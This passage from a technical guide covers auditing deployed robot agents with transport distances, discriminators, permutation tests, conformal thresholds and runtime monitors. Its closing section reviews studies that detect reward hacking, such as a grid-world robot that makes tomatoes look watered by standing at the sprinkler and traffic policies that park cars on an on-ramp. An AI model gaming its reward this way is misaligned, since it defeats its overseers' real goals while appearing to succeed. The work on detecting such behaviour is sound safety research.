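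Zhu and colleagues recommend setting ε on the scale of typical ground costs, such as their median. If ε is much too small, an ordinary computer rounds kernel entries to zero, and step 3 may then divide by zero. For example, a cost of 20 m and an ε of 0.02 m give an entry of e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Calculating with logarithms avoids this problem. In Cuturi's experiments on images of handwritten digits, setting ε to about a ninth of the median cost usually gave the best classification. Even with quite small ε, his distances stayed about 10 per cent above the exact ones.

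The stopping rule also matters. Cuturi ran 20 rounds on the digits, while Chang, Fujimoto and colleagues, in *Imitation Learning from Observation through Optimal Transport*, allowed up to 20,000. They also compared solvers on runs of a simulated hopping robot, and at very small ε Sinkhorn gave lower totals than a network simplex solver. No valid plan can cost less than the optimal one, so perhaps the simplex solver stopped early, the Sinkhorn plans slightly broke the constraints, or the totals included the entropy term. An auditor who saves the plan can check by adding up its rows, its columns and its cost.

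### Why a perfect match doesn't score zero

If the logs and the reference both have weights (0.5, 0.5), the exact transport cost is zero. The Sinkhorn plan still swaps some mass between the aisle and the bay, so its transport cost is about 0.119. An auditor who didn't know about this bias might conclude that a robot had drifted even though its logs matched the reference.

The bias can also hide a real change. For the reference with weights (0.8, 0.2), an audit that reports the full regularised objective (the cost plus the extra term) gives 0.200 for a robot that matches the reference exactly. It also gives 0.200 for a robot that never leaves the aisle, because only one plan is possible for that robot and that plan moves 0.2 of the mass.

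The Sinkhorn divergence corrects for this by subtracting half of each distribution's objective against itself:

$$S_\varepsilon(a,b)=\mathrm{OT}_\varepsilon(a,b)-\tfrac12\,\mathrm{OT}_\varepsilon(a,a)-\tfrac12\,\mathrm{OT}_\varepsilon(b,b).$$

It is zero for the matching robot and about 0.100 for the one that stays in the aisle. For the original pair of weights, it is 0.379 − ½(0.283 + 0.200), or about 0.137.

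| What the software reports | Logs to reference | Logs to themselves | Reference to itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact cost | 0.300 | 0 | 0 |
| Cost of the Sinkhorn plan | 0.3115 | 0.119 | 0.092 |
| Full objective, with the KL term | 0.379 | 0.283 | 0.200 |
| Full objective, with Cuturi's entropy term | −0.218 | −0.410 | −0.300 |
| Sinkhorn divergence | 0.137 | 0 | 0 |

Cuturi subtracts ε times the plan's entropy instead of adding the KL term. This gives the same plan but shifts the objective by a constant, which can make it negative. The constant cancels in the Sinkhorn divergence, so 0.137 is right under either convention. Subtracting the plans' self-costs without the entropy or KL term would give about 0.206.

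The Sinkhorn divergence approaches the exact value of 0.300 as ε shrinks, but at a fixed ε it isn't an estimate of that value. Zhu and colleagues point out that it also isn't a true distance. Sinkhorn divergences from two audits are comparable only if both used the same ε and ground cost.

### Sampling error

Even the exact cost contains sampling error, which makes it positive when both samples come from the same policy. In d ≥ 3 dimensions, this error shrinks roughly like n^(−1/d), where n is the sample size.

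If n points fill a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, each has about 1/n of the volume to itself, a small cube with sides of length n^(−1/d). A point from a second sample is typically about that far from its nearest neighbour in the first. With 1,000 points, this distance is about 0.1 in three dimensions and 0.5 in ten. Halving it in ten dimensions takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as much data, or about a million points.

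The relevant dimension is the number of ways the states vary, which may be much smaller than the number of columns in the log. But logged steps aren't independent samples. A robot that records its state ten times a second produces ten nearly identical states, so recording more often adds much less information than recording more episodes.

On average, sampling error makes the measured distance larger than the true one. A group of episodes with 50 demonstrations will therefore tend to look further from its reference than a group with 5,000, even if the robots behave equally well in both. Several methods reduce this problem, but each has drawbacks.

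**Projection** keeps only a few variables, or a few combinations of them, so that d is small. With straight-line distance, it never moves states farther apart, and it removes any difference in the variables it drops. The auditor should choose variables based on their relevance to safety, before looking at the logs.

**Slicing** projects all the states onto many random directions and averages the one-dimensional transport distances. In one dimension, with samples of equal size, the auditor can find the optimal plan without a solver by sorting both lists and pairing them in order. Zhu and colleagues give the time for L directions as O(LdN + LN log N), which is practical even for large logs. But slicing dilutes a change in a single variable. If one of 50 variables shifts by 1 unit and nothing else changes, the ordinary distance is 1 and the sliced distance is only about 0.11. Slicing also assumes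 straight-line distance, so the auditor would have to turn a penalty for the walkway into an extra coordinate.

**Subsampling** saves time but increases sampling error. Averaging over many subsamples steadies the result but does not remove the upward bias. Subsampling is most useful for making comparisons fair, because the auditor can draw the same number of states from every group. Dadashi and colleagues kept one step in 20 of most of their demonstrations to simulate scarce data. An auditor who thinned logs this way would miss a five-step near-collision three times out of four.

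**Entropic smoothing** uses the same extra term as Sinkhorn's method. *Massively scalable Sinkhorn distances via the Nyström method* (2018) notes that Sinkhorn distances appear to behave better statistically than exact ones, both in theory and in practice. If the term's weight ε is fixed, the error with n samples shrinks like n^(−1/2) in any dimension, but the constant grows as ε gets smaller. A larger ε gives a steadier estimate that is less sensitive to small differences between states.

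### Outliers and unequal mass

Ordinary transport has to match every logged state, so one faulty position reading that puts a robot 10 km away can dominate the distance for a whole delivery. Partial transport can leave that reading out, but it can also leave out a violation, as it did with the walkway. Auditors who use it should save the omitted states and review them first, since they tend to be the farthest from the demonstrations.

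Unbalanced transport allows a mismatch in mass but charges for it. In the form Zhu and colleagues describe, it minimises

$$\sum_{i,j}C_{ij}\,\Gamma_{ij}+\lambda_1\,\mathrm{KL}(\Gamma\text{'s row sums}\,\|\,a)+\lambda_2\,\mathrm{KL}(\Gamma\text{'s column sums}\,\|\,b),$$

with a version of KL that also works when the totals differ. Large λ₁ and λ₂ bring back the ordinary problem.

Small penalties cap the distance. Suppose one logged state and one reference state are a distance c apart, and both penalties equal λ. The best plan moves a fraction e^(−c/2λ) of the mass, and the total is 2λ(1 − e^(−c/2λ)), which never exceeds 2λ. With λ at 5 m, the total is 1.8 m for states 2 m apart, 8.6 m for states 20 m apart, and about 10 m for states very far apart. The cap limits the effect of the broken position reading, but it also limits the effect of any extra ground cost the auditor has assigned to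 the walkway. Both penalties therefore need to be large compared with the ground cost of the worst violation.

Relaxing only the reference side is more useful for audits. The row constraints stay strict, so the plan must match every logged state, but it can leave some demonstrations unmatched for a small penalty. This helps when the reference includes staged hazards, such as blocked aisles or sudden pedestrians, because an ordinary delivery shouldn't look unusual for lacking them. The auditor can no longer notice when approved behaviour has stopped, so they should also run the ordinary calculation on the pooled logs.

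The same formula handles unequal amounts of mass. If the auditor uses step counts instead of shares, a 300-step delivery has 100 more units of mass than a 200-step demonstration, and the penalty applies to the extra time.

### A score for each logged state

A distance for a whole episode doesn't tell a reviewer where to look in it. The transport plan does, because it lists what happened to the mass of every logged state. The average cost of moving the mass of state i is

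$$s_i=\frac{1}{a_i}\sum_j C_{ij}\,\Gamma_{ij},$$

and the total cost is the average of these scores, weighted by a_i. A reviewer can plot s_i against time and start with the peaks.

*Optimal Transport for Offline Imitation Learning* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) uses nearly the same numbers to train agents. Its method, Optimal Transport Reward labelling, takes a few expert demonstrations and recorded runs that have no rewards. For each run, it computes the cost matrix and a Sinkhorn plan, then sets each step's reward to minus its transport cost, without dividing by a_i. With several demonstrations, it solves the transport problem for each one separately and keeps the labels from the best match. An ordinary training algorithm then learns from the labelled runs.

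Labelling 1,000 runs of 1,000 steps each took about a minute. In simulated tasks, agents trained on labels from a single demonstration consistently did about as well as agents trained on the true rewards. This is good evidence that the labels track task performance in those simulators, but little evidence about safety, because the demonstrations were the runs with the highest reward.

A state can score high without being unusual. The charger was in the demonstrations, but half of the time that the robot with the ageing battery spent there has no counterpart in them, so the transport plan has to match that time to other states. If the auditor instead scored each state by its distance to the nearest reference state, the charger would score zero. *Minimal Ingredients for Reward Assignment from Expert Demonstrations* (2025) describes a method by Lyu and co-authors (2024) that rewards steps in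 this simpler way. Only tests can show which score is better at finding failures.

The scores can also depend on the solver, even when the total doesn't. In the battery example, one optimal plan moves half of the charger's surplus to the bay and half to the aisle. Another moves the whole surplus to the bay and shifts some of the bay's mass to the aisle. Both plans total 1.5 m, but the first gives the charger a score of 7.5 m and the bay 0, while the second gives them 5 m and 2 m. An exact solver may return either plan. Sinkhorn's plan is unique for a given ε, so it is a good choice for scores even if the auditor reports the exact total.

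### Matching states as they arrive

Computing the optimal plan requires the whole episode, but an agent in training benefits from a reward at every step. Primal Wasserstein Imitation Learning, by Dadashi and colleagues, therefore builds a plan greedily. Each of the D reference state-action pairs starts with capacity 1/D. When the agent takes a step, the method assigns that step's mass to the nearest pair with capacity left, moves on to the next nearest if that pair fills up, and never changes earlier matches. The distance between pairs is Euclidean, with each variable first divided by its standard deviation in the demonstrations.

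The greedy plan satisfies the row and column constraints, so its cost can't be lower than the optimal cost. In the paper's three-state example, the greedy plan has a cost of 7, compared with an optimal cost of 5.

For an auditor, the greedy method's errors in individual scores are a bigger problem than its error in the total. Suppose the reference has one state at 0 m and one at 10 m, and a robot is logged first at 4 m and then at 0 m. The greedy method matches the first state to the closer reference state, at 0 m, which leaves 10 m for the second. The scores are then 4 m and 10 m, with an average of 7 m. The optimal plan matches the first state to 10 m and the second to 0 m, so the scores are 6 m and 0 m, with an average of 3 m. A reviewer using the greedy scores would check the second state first, even though it is identical to a reference state.

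Chang and colleagues found that greedy totals were also looser than Sinkhorn totals when ε was below about 0.4 on their scale, and that agents trained with greedy matching did worse. Greedy matching may be useful for live monitoring, but an auditor with complete logs has little reason to use it. Other methods restrict the transport plan to matches between nearby time steps, which matters when the order of events makes a run dangerous.

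### Estimating KL with a classifier

To estimate KL or chi-squared on continuous states, Laidlaw and colleagues train their discriminator, the network g that separates the two samples, by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim p}\left[\ln(1+e^{-g(s)})\right]+\mathbb{E}_{s\sim q}\left[\ln(1+e^{g(s)})\right].$$

With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the best g(s) is exactly ln(p(s)/q(s)). Over the logged states, the average of g(s) is the KL divergence and the average of e^(g(s)) − 1 is chi-squared. In the battery example, g is ln 2, about 0.693, at the charger, −0.087 in the aisle and −0.182 in the bay. Weighting these by the logged shares gives 0.045, which agrees with the direct calculation.

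For the robots in the walkway, the true KL is infinite, and the estimate depends on when training stops because the loss keeps falling as g rises there. The estimated KL is about 0.41 if training stops when g has reached 5 in the walkway, and about 1.91 if it stops when g has reached 20.

The same thing can happen when the true value is finite. *Featurized Density Ratio Estimation* (2021) considers two bell curves with standard deviation 1, centred on m and −m, whose log density ratio is 2m times the position. If m is 3 and there are 100 samples from each curve, there is at least a 75% chance that a single threshold separates the two sets of samples perfectly. The best-fitting slope is then infinite, although the true slope is 6.

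*Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* (2020) reports that classifiers typically estimate density ratios well when the KL divergence between the two distributions is below about 20 nats, and are often badly wrong above that. In its experiments, exponentially more data reduced the error only linearly. The limit may be lower than 20 nats, since the estimates are already noticeably off in a two-dimensional example in *Featurized Density Ratio Estimation* with a KL divergence of only 9. The telescoping method trains a chain of classifiers on intermediate distributions that are closer together. *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (2023) argues that this applies each classifier to data unlike its training data, and instead trains a single classifier on several distributions at once.

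An auditor can check for saturation by holding out whole episodes from training and testing the discriminator on them. Holding out single steps isn't enough, because their neighbours in the training data are nearly identical. If the discriminator is almost always right on the held-out episodes, the two sets of states differ greatly, but the estimated KL is not reliable. *Flow-Based Density Ratio Estimation for Intractable Distributions with Applications in Genomics* (2026) suggests plotting a histogram of the log-ratios for each sample, since the log-ratios become extreme when the overlap is poor.

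### Settings to record

Another auditor with the same logs should be able to get the same number. That requires a record of:

- **The data:** which episodes and demonstrations went in, how many states each contributed, how the auditor weighted or thinned them, and the random seeds.
- **The ground cost:** the fields in each state, the scaling of each variable, any surcharges, the version of any embedding network, and the median and maximum of the cost matrix.
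- **The quantity:** exact cost, cost of the Sinkhorn plan, full objective or Sinkhorn divergence, and whether the software took a root at the end.
- **The solver:** its name and version, the value of ε in the units of the ground cost, the stopping rule, the number of rounds it actually ran, and the largest error in any row or column sum.
- **Any approximation:** the variables kept in a projection, the number of slices, the fraction moved in partial transport, or the penalties in unbalanced transport.
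- **Any discriminator:** the network's design, the length of training, its accuracy on held-out episodes and the histograms of its log-ratios.
- **The plan:** the saved matrix, or at least its nonzero entries, so that others can recompute the total and the score of each state.

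## Turning distances into flags

To interpret a distance, the auditor needs to know the null distribution, which is the range of distances that arise when both samples come from acceptable behaviour. Two sets of acceptable episodes still lie some distance apart because orders, traffic and luck vary from day to day. A distance of 1.5 m is unremarkable if approved episodes usually lie about 1.4 m from the reference, but the auditor should investigate it if approved episodes never lie more than 0.5 m away.

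### How much distance comes from chance

In the four-location warehouse, the approved robots spend 60 per cent of their time in the aisle, 30 per cent in the bay and 10 per cent at the charger. If the auditor draws two samples of n independent states from these shares, their expected total variation is roughly

$$\sum_s \sqrt{\frac{q(s)\,(1-q(s))}{\pi n}},$$

where q(s) is the share of time in state s and π is the number 3.14. With 1,000 states on each side, this is about 0.02. The robot with the ageing battery was 0.10 from the reference, so it would stand out clearly.

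But successive states aren't independent. Suppose that at each step a robot has a 10 per cent chance of moving to a location drawn at random from the same shares, and otherwise stays where it is. A thousand of its steps then contain only as much information about the shares as 50 independent ones. With 50 in the formula, chance alone gives a total variation of about 0.10, as large as the real shift. An auditor who treated the 1,000 steps as independent would flag anything above about 0.05, including most pairs of samples from the same robot.

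Chwialkowski, Sejdinovic and Gretton (2014) measured this error in *A Wild Bootstrap for Degenerate Kernel Tests*. They compared samples with identical distributions, using an MMD test that should have raised false alarms 5 per cent of the time. The false alarm rate was 4.0 per cent with independent data, 52.8 per cent when one sample came from an algorithm that generates each point from the previous one, and 68.0 per cent when both did. On synthetic sounds it was over 96 per cent.

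### A permutation test for the whole deployment

The remedy is to treat each episode as a single unit. To test whether the deployment as a whole has changed:

1. Compute the distance between the logs and the reference.
2. Put the episodes from both into one pile and deal them at random into two new piles of the original sizes, keeping every episode whole. If the audit matches episodes by task, do this within each group.
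3. Compute the distance between the new piles.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, say B = 999.
5. Count how many of the shuffled distances are at least as large as the real one, and compute

$$p=\frac{1+\text{count}}{B+1}.$$

6. Report a change if p is at most α, the false-alarm rate chosen in advance.

If 12 of the 999 shuffled distances are at least as large as the real one, p is (12 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.013. The added 1s count the real arrangement, which is itself one of the possible ones. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) shows why including it matters for an exact test. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) warns that many software packages leave it out and can return a p-value of exactly zero, which would remain significant after any correction for running many tests.

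If nothing has changed, the test reports a change with probability at most α, whichever distance measure is used and however many episodes there are. The test also accounts for the upward bias from sampling error, because the shuffled piles are the same size as the real ones and the error inflates their distances too.

The guarantee requires episodes to be exchangeable when nothing has changed, meaning that every way of splitting them into the two groups was equally likely. Human demonstrations and robot logs are not exchangeable because people steer differently than the agent does, so with enough data the test will always report a change. Approved episodes from an earlier version of the agent are a better reference. If episodes from the same shift resemble one another, the auditor should shuffle whole shifts instead of individual episodes.

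A permutation test on only a few episodes cannot produce a small p-value, however long the episodes are. There are only 20 ways to split three logged episodes and three demonstrations into two groups of three, and swapping the groups leaves a symmetric distance unchanged, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.10. With 100,000 episodes, a harmless difference can produce a tiny p-value, so the auditor should always report the distance as well.

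Solving a thousand transport problems can take a long time. *Minimax-Optimal Two-Sample Test with Sliced Wasserstein* (Tran and Schreuder, 2025) reduces the work by projecting and sorting the data once and reusing the result for every shuffle. The method shuffles single observations, which it assumes are independent, so an auditor would have to change that step to shuffle whole episodes instead.

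Some agents never stop, so their logs are one long series without episodes. For such series, Chwialkowski and colleagues multiply the terms of the MMD calculation by random weights that change slowly, which preserves the dependence between neighbouring steps. The best version lowered the two inflated false-alarm rates to 5.2 and 6.0 per cent, but the rate for the sounds was still between 11 and 15 per cent.

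### A threshold for single episodes

To decide which episodes someone should read, the auditor can use split conformal prediction, which sets a threshold from the ranks of approved scores:

1. Set aside N approved episodes that are not in the reference and that nobody used to choose the ground cost.
2. Score each one by its distance from the reference, exactly as the audit will score the logs.
3. Choose the acceptable false-alarm rate α.
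4. Sort the N scores and take the k-th smallest as the threshold, where k is (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
5. Flag every logged episode that scores above it.

*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) explains why this works. If the new episode is exchangeable with the N others, its score is equally likely to take any of the N + 1 ranks. The probability of flagging an acceptable episode is therefore at most α, whatever the distribution of the scores.

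*Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) uses 19 successful runs and a target false-alarm rate, α, of 5 per cent. The threshold is the kth lowest score, and k is 20 × 0.95 = 19, so the threshold is the highest of the 19 scores. With 18 runs, k would be 19 × 0.95 = 18.05, rounded up to 19, and no threshold would exist because there would be only 18 scores. A false-alarm rate of 1 per cent requires at least 99 runs.

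The guarantee holds on average over the calibration sets the auditor might have drawn. If the threshold is the highest of 19 scores, the probability that the true false-alarm rate exceeds 10 per cent is 0.9¹⁹, or about 13.5 per cent. With 200 calibration episodes and the same α, that probability is below 1 per cent. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) offers a stricter method whose guarantee holds for all but a chosen fraction of calibration sets, though it sometimes detects fewer outliers.

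Correlation within an episode is not a problem here because each episode contributes one score. If a detector updates its score during the episode, the auditor can use the highest value. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) shows that this limits the chance of a false alarm at any point in a successful run. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) calls the approach simple but conservative. Alternatively, the threshold can vary over the episode, as in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* and *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026). *Robot-WATCHDOG* uses a plain percentile without the N + 1 correction, so it describes its error rate as approximate.

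Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, flag individual states using a cut-off calculated from a formula. The formula's false-alarm rate is reliable only if the state features for each action follow a bell curve. Even an accurate rate of 1 per cent per state would mean about ten false alarms in an ordinary 1,000-step episode.

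An auditor can make exchangeability plausible by drawing the calibration episodes at random from the logs, having a reviewer watch them, and keeping the acceptable ones, so that they come from the same robots and weeks as the episodes under audit. But if the whole fleet has drifted in a way the reviewer finds acceptable, the threshold will shift too, and only the comparison with older episodes will show the change.

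None of this limits how many unsafe episodes the audit misses. Feldman and colleagues can limit misses because they have examples of failure. A person stops each run when it becomes unsafe, and the system later warns whenever the robot comes close enough to a state where a person stopped a run. They also use ranks to set this distance, so that on average the warnings miss no more than a chosen share of future unsafe runs. This works only for the kinds of failure people have already stopped.

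### Monitoring an agent while it runs

An operator may want an alarm during deployment, without waiting for the end of the month. The monitors of Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Monitoring*, check whether a model still predicts a system's next state well. For an audit, the model would come from the approved demonstrations. The monitor works as follows:

1. Before each step, the model gives a probability for every possible next state.
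2. After the step, the monitor scores the prediction. The Brier score, for example, adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and what happened (1 for the actual state, 0 for the others), so it runs from 0 for a perfect prediction to 2.
3. The monitor updates the average score and N, a running sum of squared deviations from that average.
4. It reports the average plus or minus

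$$\varepsilon_t=\frac{\sqrt{2.13\,N g+1.76\,\sigma^2g^2}+1.33\,\sigma g}{t},\qquad g=2\ln\!\left(\frac{\pi\ln N}{\sqrt6}\right)+\ln\frac{2}{\delta}.$$

Here t is the number of steps so far, σ is the range of the score (2 for Brier) and δ is the permitted error probability. If δ is 5 per cent and the squared deviations average 0.25, the margin is about 0.43 after 100 steps, 0.09 after 1,000 and 0.02 after 10,000.

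With probability at least 1 − δ, the interval contains the model's true average expected score at every step of the run, so the operator can check it as often as they like. The steps don't have to be independent, but the score has to be bounded, and the true probabilities of the next state have to be fixed before the model makes its prediction.

Even a perfect model scores badly when the next state is largely random, so a single average score is hard to interpret. Henzinger and colleagues therefore also monitor the difference between two models' scores. An auditor could compare the model of approved behaviour with one that assigns every possible next state the same probability, and raise an alarm once the interval shows that the equal-probability model predicts better.

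The experiments on known random systems compared a damaged model with four others. When the damaged model's transition probabilities were inverted, the monitor decided which model was better after an average of 29 to 78 observations. With milder random errors, it usually took between 63 and 562 observations, and in 4 of 32 comparisons it reached no decision within 1,000.

The average covers the whole run, which makes late changes hard to see. After 9,500 ordinary steps, 500 steps that each score 0.4 worse move the average by only 0.02. Restarting the monitor every shift helps, although each restart adds another chance of a false alarm. The same interval works for other bounded numbers, so an auditor could track the share of flagged episodes by recording 1 for each flagged episode and 0 for the rest.

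### Why most flags are false

Suppose an audit covers 10,000 episodes, of which 50 are unsafe, and its detector flags 78 per cent of the unsafe episodes and 17.54 per cent of the safe ones. These are the rates at which Yu and colleagues' detector flagged failed and successful runs, respectively, of a robot hanging up a mug.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 39 | 11 | 50 |
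| Safe | 1,745 | 8,205 | 9,950 |
| All | 1,784 | 8,216 | 10,000 |

Only 39 of the 1,784 flags are right, a precision of about 2 per cent. At five minutes per episode, a reviewer would need about 149 hours to read them all and would find one unsafe episode for every 46 read. The false flags outnumber the true ones because there are 199 times as many safe episodes as unsafe ones. With the same 39 detections, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.4 per cent for half the flags to be right.

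The auditor can also aim for a given precision by controlling the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of flagged episodes that are acceptable. The auditor first turns each episode's score into a p-value, (1 + c)/(N + 1), where c is the number of the N calibration scores that are at least as high. For a permitted rate q, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure then finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest of the m p-values is at most kq/m, and flags the k episodes with the smallest p-values.

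These p-values depend on one another because they all use the same calibration set, a problem that *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) also analyses. Bates and colleagues prove that the procedure still controls the false discovery rate on average. They also show that the dependence invalidates Fisher's test, a standard way to combine many p-values into one. With three times as many test cases as calibration cases, the test's error rate is 20.5 per cent instead of the nominal 5 per cent.

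The procedure needs a large calibration set. To flag 40 of 10,000 episodes with q at 10 per cent, the auditor needs their p-values to be no larger than 40 × 0.1/10,000 = 0.0004. With N calibration episodes, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(N + 1), so the auditor needs at least 2,499 approved episodes for calibration alone, which few audits will have.

### Reading a fixed number of episodes

If the reviewers have time to read 200 episodes, it's more practical to rank all 10,000 by score and read the top 200. The auditor then doesn't need a threshold, and the usefulness of the score depends on how many unsafe episodes are among those 200.

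The two rates above don't determine how many unsafe episodes the auditor will find by reading the 200 with the highest scores. On average, 200 episodes chosen at random would include one unsafe episode, and 200 chosen at random from the flagged ones would include about four. Reading the top 200 will find all 39 flagged unsafe episodes if the detector scores them highest, but none if it scores them below the 1,745 flagged safe ones. The auditor can get some idea of the result beforehand by mixing episodes with planted violations into approved ones and counting how many of the planted ones reach the top 2 per cent.

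Ranking always takes up all the reviewers' time, even in a month when nothing went wrong. The list can also fill with near-identical, harmless episodes, such as 150 deliveries past the same new shelf. Reviewers can group such episodes and read a few from each group.

I would reserve a quarter of the review budget for episodes drawn at random. Reviewing these shows what the ranking tends to miss and gives an estimate of the share of episodes that are unsafe that doesn't depend on the detector. However, 50 clean episodes are far from enough to prove that rare disasters never happen.

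### Repeated tests

An auditor who tests an unchanged deployment every day at α = 5 per cent has a 79 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days, if the tests are independent. With ten task groups there are 300 tests a month and about 15 false alarms. The simplest correction divides α by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/300, or about 0.00017. A permutation test then needs at least 5,999 shuffles, because fewer can't produce a p-value that small.

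This correction can be stricter than necessary when the tests overlap, as they do if the auditor examines the last 30 days every morning. Greenberg and Mannor (2020), in *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, simulate the whole schedule instead. An auditor could do the same by drawing approved episodes at random to make an artificial month, running every planned test on it and recording the smallest p-value. After repeating this many times, the auditor sets the p-value limit so that only 5 per cent of the artificial months would have raised an alarm.

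Greenberg and Mannor sample whole episodes, which matters because the rewards of their simulated running robot stayed correlated for hundreds of steps. Even with 40 tests per episode for 50 episodes, only about 5 per cent of runs had a false alarm. They monitored rewards, but the method works for any number logged over episodes. They also ran tests over the last 5 and the last 50 episodes in parallel. The short window caught a large change quickly, but only the long window detected a slight one.

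### When a threshold stops being valid

A threshold may become wrong within months of being set. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists changing conditions, operators' habits, worn hardware and drifting sensors as reasons why conformal guarantees don't strictly hold in deployment. An unexpectedly high share of flagged episodes is one warning sign. If the threshold should flag 5 per cent of acceptable episodes and it flags 12 per cent of the logs, either the agent has changed or the threshold is out of date. Reading a random sample of the flagged episodes helps the auditor decide which.

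If the threshold is out of date, the auditor needs newly approved episodes to reset it. Yu and colleagues describe adjusting their threshold after every miss and false alarm, which requires someone to find out promptly how each run ended. In their evaluation, they set the threshold using 30 runs and tested it unchanged on 30 others.

An auditor has to freeze the threshold before the evaluation, because tuning a detector on the data used to report its accuracy makes it look better than it is. If an auditor tries 20 unrelated scores on 40 labelled episodes, and each is no better than a coin toss, the best will typically seem right about 65 per cent of the time. Lowering a threshold after seeing which failures it missed inflates the reported accuracy in the same way, but less visibly. The auditor therefore needs separate sets of approved episodes to serve as the reference, tune the ground cost,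 set the threshold and measure false alarms.

### Where in the episode to look

Suppose a flagged 200-step delivery is 3 m from the reference. If ten of its states have transport scores of 40 m each, they contribute 10 × 40/200 = 2 m of the 3 m, and the reviewer should watch those steps first. If every step scores 3 m, there is no incident to look for, and the more likely explanation is a misaligned sensor or a delivery in the wrong task group.

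The cause of a failure often comes before the peak. A robot may grip a mug badly and only drop it 50 steps later. When Yu and colleagues' detector raises an alarm, the robot goes back to the latest step at which the distance for the run so far was at most a fifth of its value at the alarm. A reviewer could start watching from that step. Yu and colleagues also report a false alarm in which the robot eventually grasped a mug but took unusually long, so a long stretch of raised scores may only mean that the robot was slow.

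High scores should also be compared with those of approved episodes. If acceptable deliveries regularly score 30 m at the crossing because traffic there varies, a score of 40 m there is less interesting than 15 m in an empty aisle. Plotting the approved episodes' usual range behind the flagged episode's scores makes the difference easy to see.

### What the audit report should state

Someone who reads the report should be able to see what each number was compared with, how many episodes people actually read and what the audit left out. For an imaginary fleet, the main findings could read like this:

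The audit covers 9,600 of March's 10,000 deliveries; the other 400 were of kinds that have no approved episodes. The matched distance from the reference was 1.9 m. In 9,999 random shuffles of whole shifts, the median distance was 1.1 m, and 39 shuffles gave 1.9 m or more (p = 0.004). This was the only test of the whole fleet that month. Before opening the March logs, the auditor set the threshold for single deliveries using 199 approved episodes from February and a target false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. It flagged 816 deliveries, compared with about 480 expected if all had been acceptable. Reviewers read the 150 with the highest scores and found 6 unsafe. They also read 50 drawn at random from all 9,600 and found none unsafe. Nobody has read the remaining flagged deliveries.

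## How well these detectors have performed in tests

Researchers have tested several of these distances on agents they already knew behaved badly. Two studies scored whole policies, much as an auditor would to check whether a deployment has changed. A third scored single runs of a robot, much as an auditor would to decide which episodes to read.

Both studies of whole policies report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a detector scores a random bad case above a random good one, so guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. It doesn't depend on how common bad cases are, so when they are rare, most of a detector's flags can be false even if its AUROC is high.

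### Early detectors based on actions

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* defined the detection task in 2022. The detector is given a trusted policy, which people have checked and found acceptable but not ideal, and has to identify which other policies are problematic. The researchers trained policies of different sizes on flawed rewards in traffic and pandemic simulators. One researcher labelled each policy by comparing its true reward with the other policies' true rewards, and the team left out ambiguous cases.

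At regular intervals during a run of the unknown policy, the detectors measured the difference between its action probabilities and those the trusted policy would have given in the same state. A policy's score was either the mean of these differences or their range (the largest minus the smallest).

| Task and flaw in the reward | Policies (problematic) | Mean Jensen-Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
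|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging traffic, one goal underweighted | 10 (7) | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.762 |
| Merging traffic, speed measured only near the merge | 16 (9) | 0.746 | 0.746 | 0.571 |
| Merging traffic, speed instead of commuting time | 23 (7) | 0.527 | 0.554 | 0.714 |
| Road bottleneck, one goal underweighted | 12 (9) | 0.889 | 0.889 | 0.741 |
| Pandemic, political cost left out | 13 (6) | 0.452 | 0.595 | 0.881 |

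Every detector scored below 0.6 on at least one task. In the third row, which covers the junction where the larger networks parked cars on the on-ramp, both means were little better than guessing.

The range did much better than the mean on that task and on the pandemic task. One plausible reason is that an average hides a few sharp disagreements. If two pandemic policies chose completely different restrictions on 10 days out of 200 and agreed on the rest, the mean difference would be 0.05 and the range would be 1. However, the range did worse than the mean on the other three tasks, and an auditor without labels wouldn't know which to use.

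The researchers also report the F-1 score, which combines precision (the share of flags that are correct) with recall (the share of problematic policies that get flagged). They used the threshold that gave the highest F-1 on the labelled policies. On the first task, all three detectors scored 0.824, the same as flagging all ten policies, which has a precision of 0.7, a recall of 1 and therefore an F-1 of 2 × 0.7/1.7. In 5 of the 15 combinations of detector and task, the best threshold did no better than flagging everything.

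The samples are also small. The first task has 7 problematic and 3 acceptable policies, which makes 21 pairs, so reversing the order of one pair changes the AUROC by almost 0.05. The results are therefore weaker evidence for ranking the action distances than for concluding that none of them worked everywhere.

### Occupancies did better than actions

In the first version of their work on correlated proxies (March 2024), Laidlaw and colleagues tested whether divergence from a safe policy could predict reward hacking. They split training runs into ten segments and counted a policy as hacking if it earned more of the flawed reward than the safe policy but less of the true reward. They then compared the KL divergence between occupancies with the KL divergence between action distributions as predictors.

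| Simulator | AUROC, occupancies | AUROC, action distributions |
|---|---|---|
| Tomato-watering grid world | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Merging traffic | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Diabetes patients | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| Pandemic | 0.94 | 0.82 |

Detectors that compared occupancies did better in all four tests, as expected from the bounds on harm. The gap was largest in the test with diabetes patients and very small in the traffic test.

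In the grid world, a robot standing at the sprinkler perceives every tomato as watered, though it has watered none. Here, the hacking policy looked closer to the safe policy than the desired policy did when the policies were compared by their actions, but farther away when they were compared by their occupancies.

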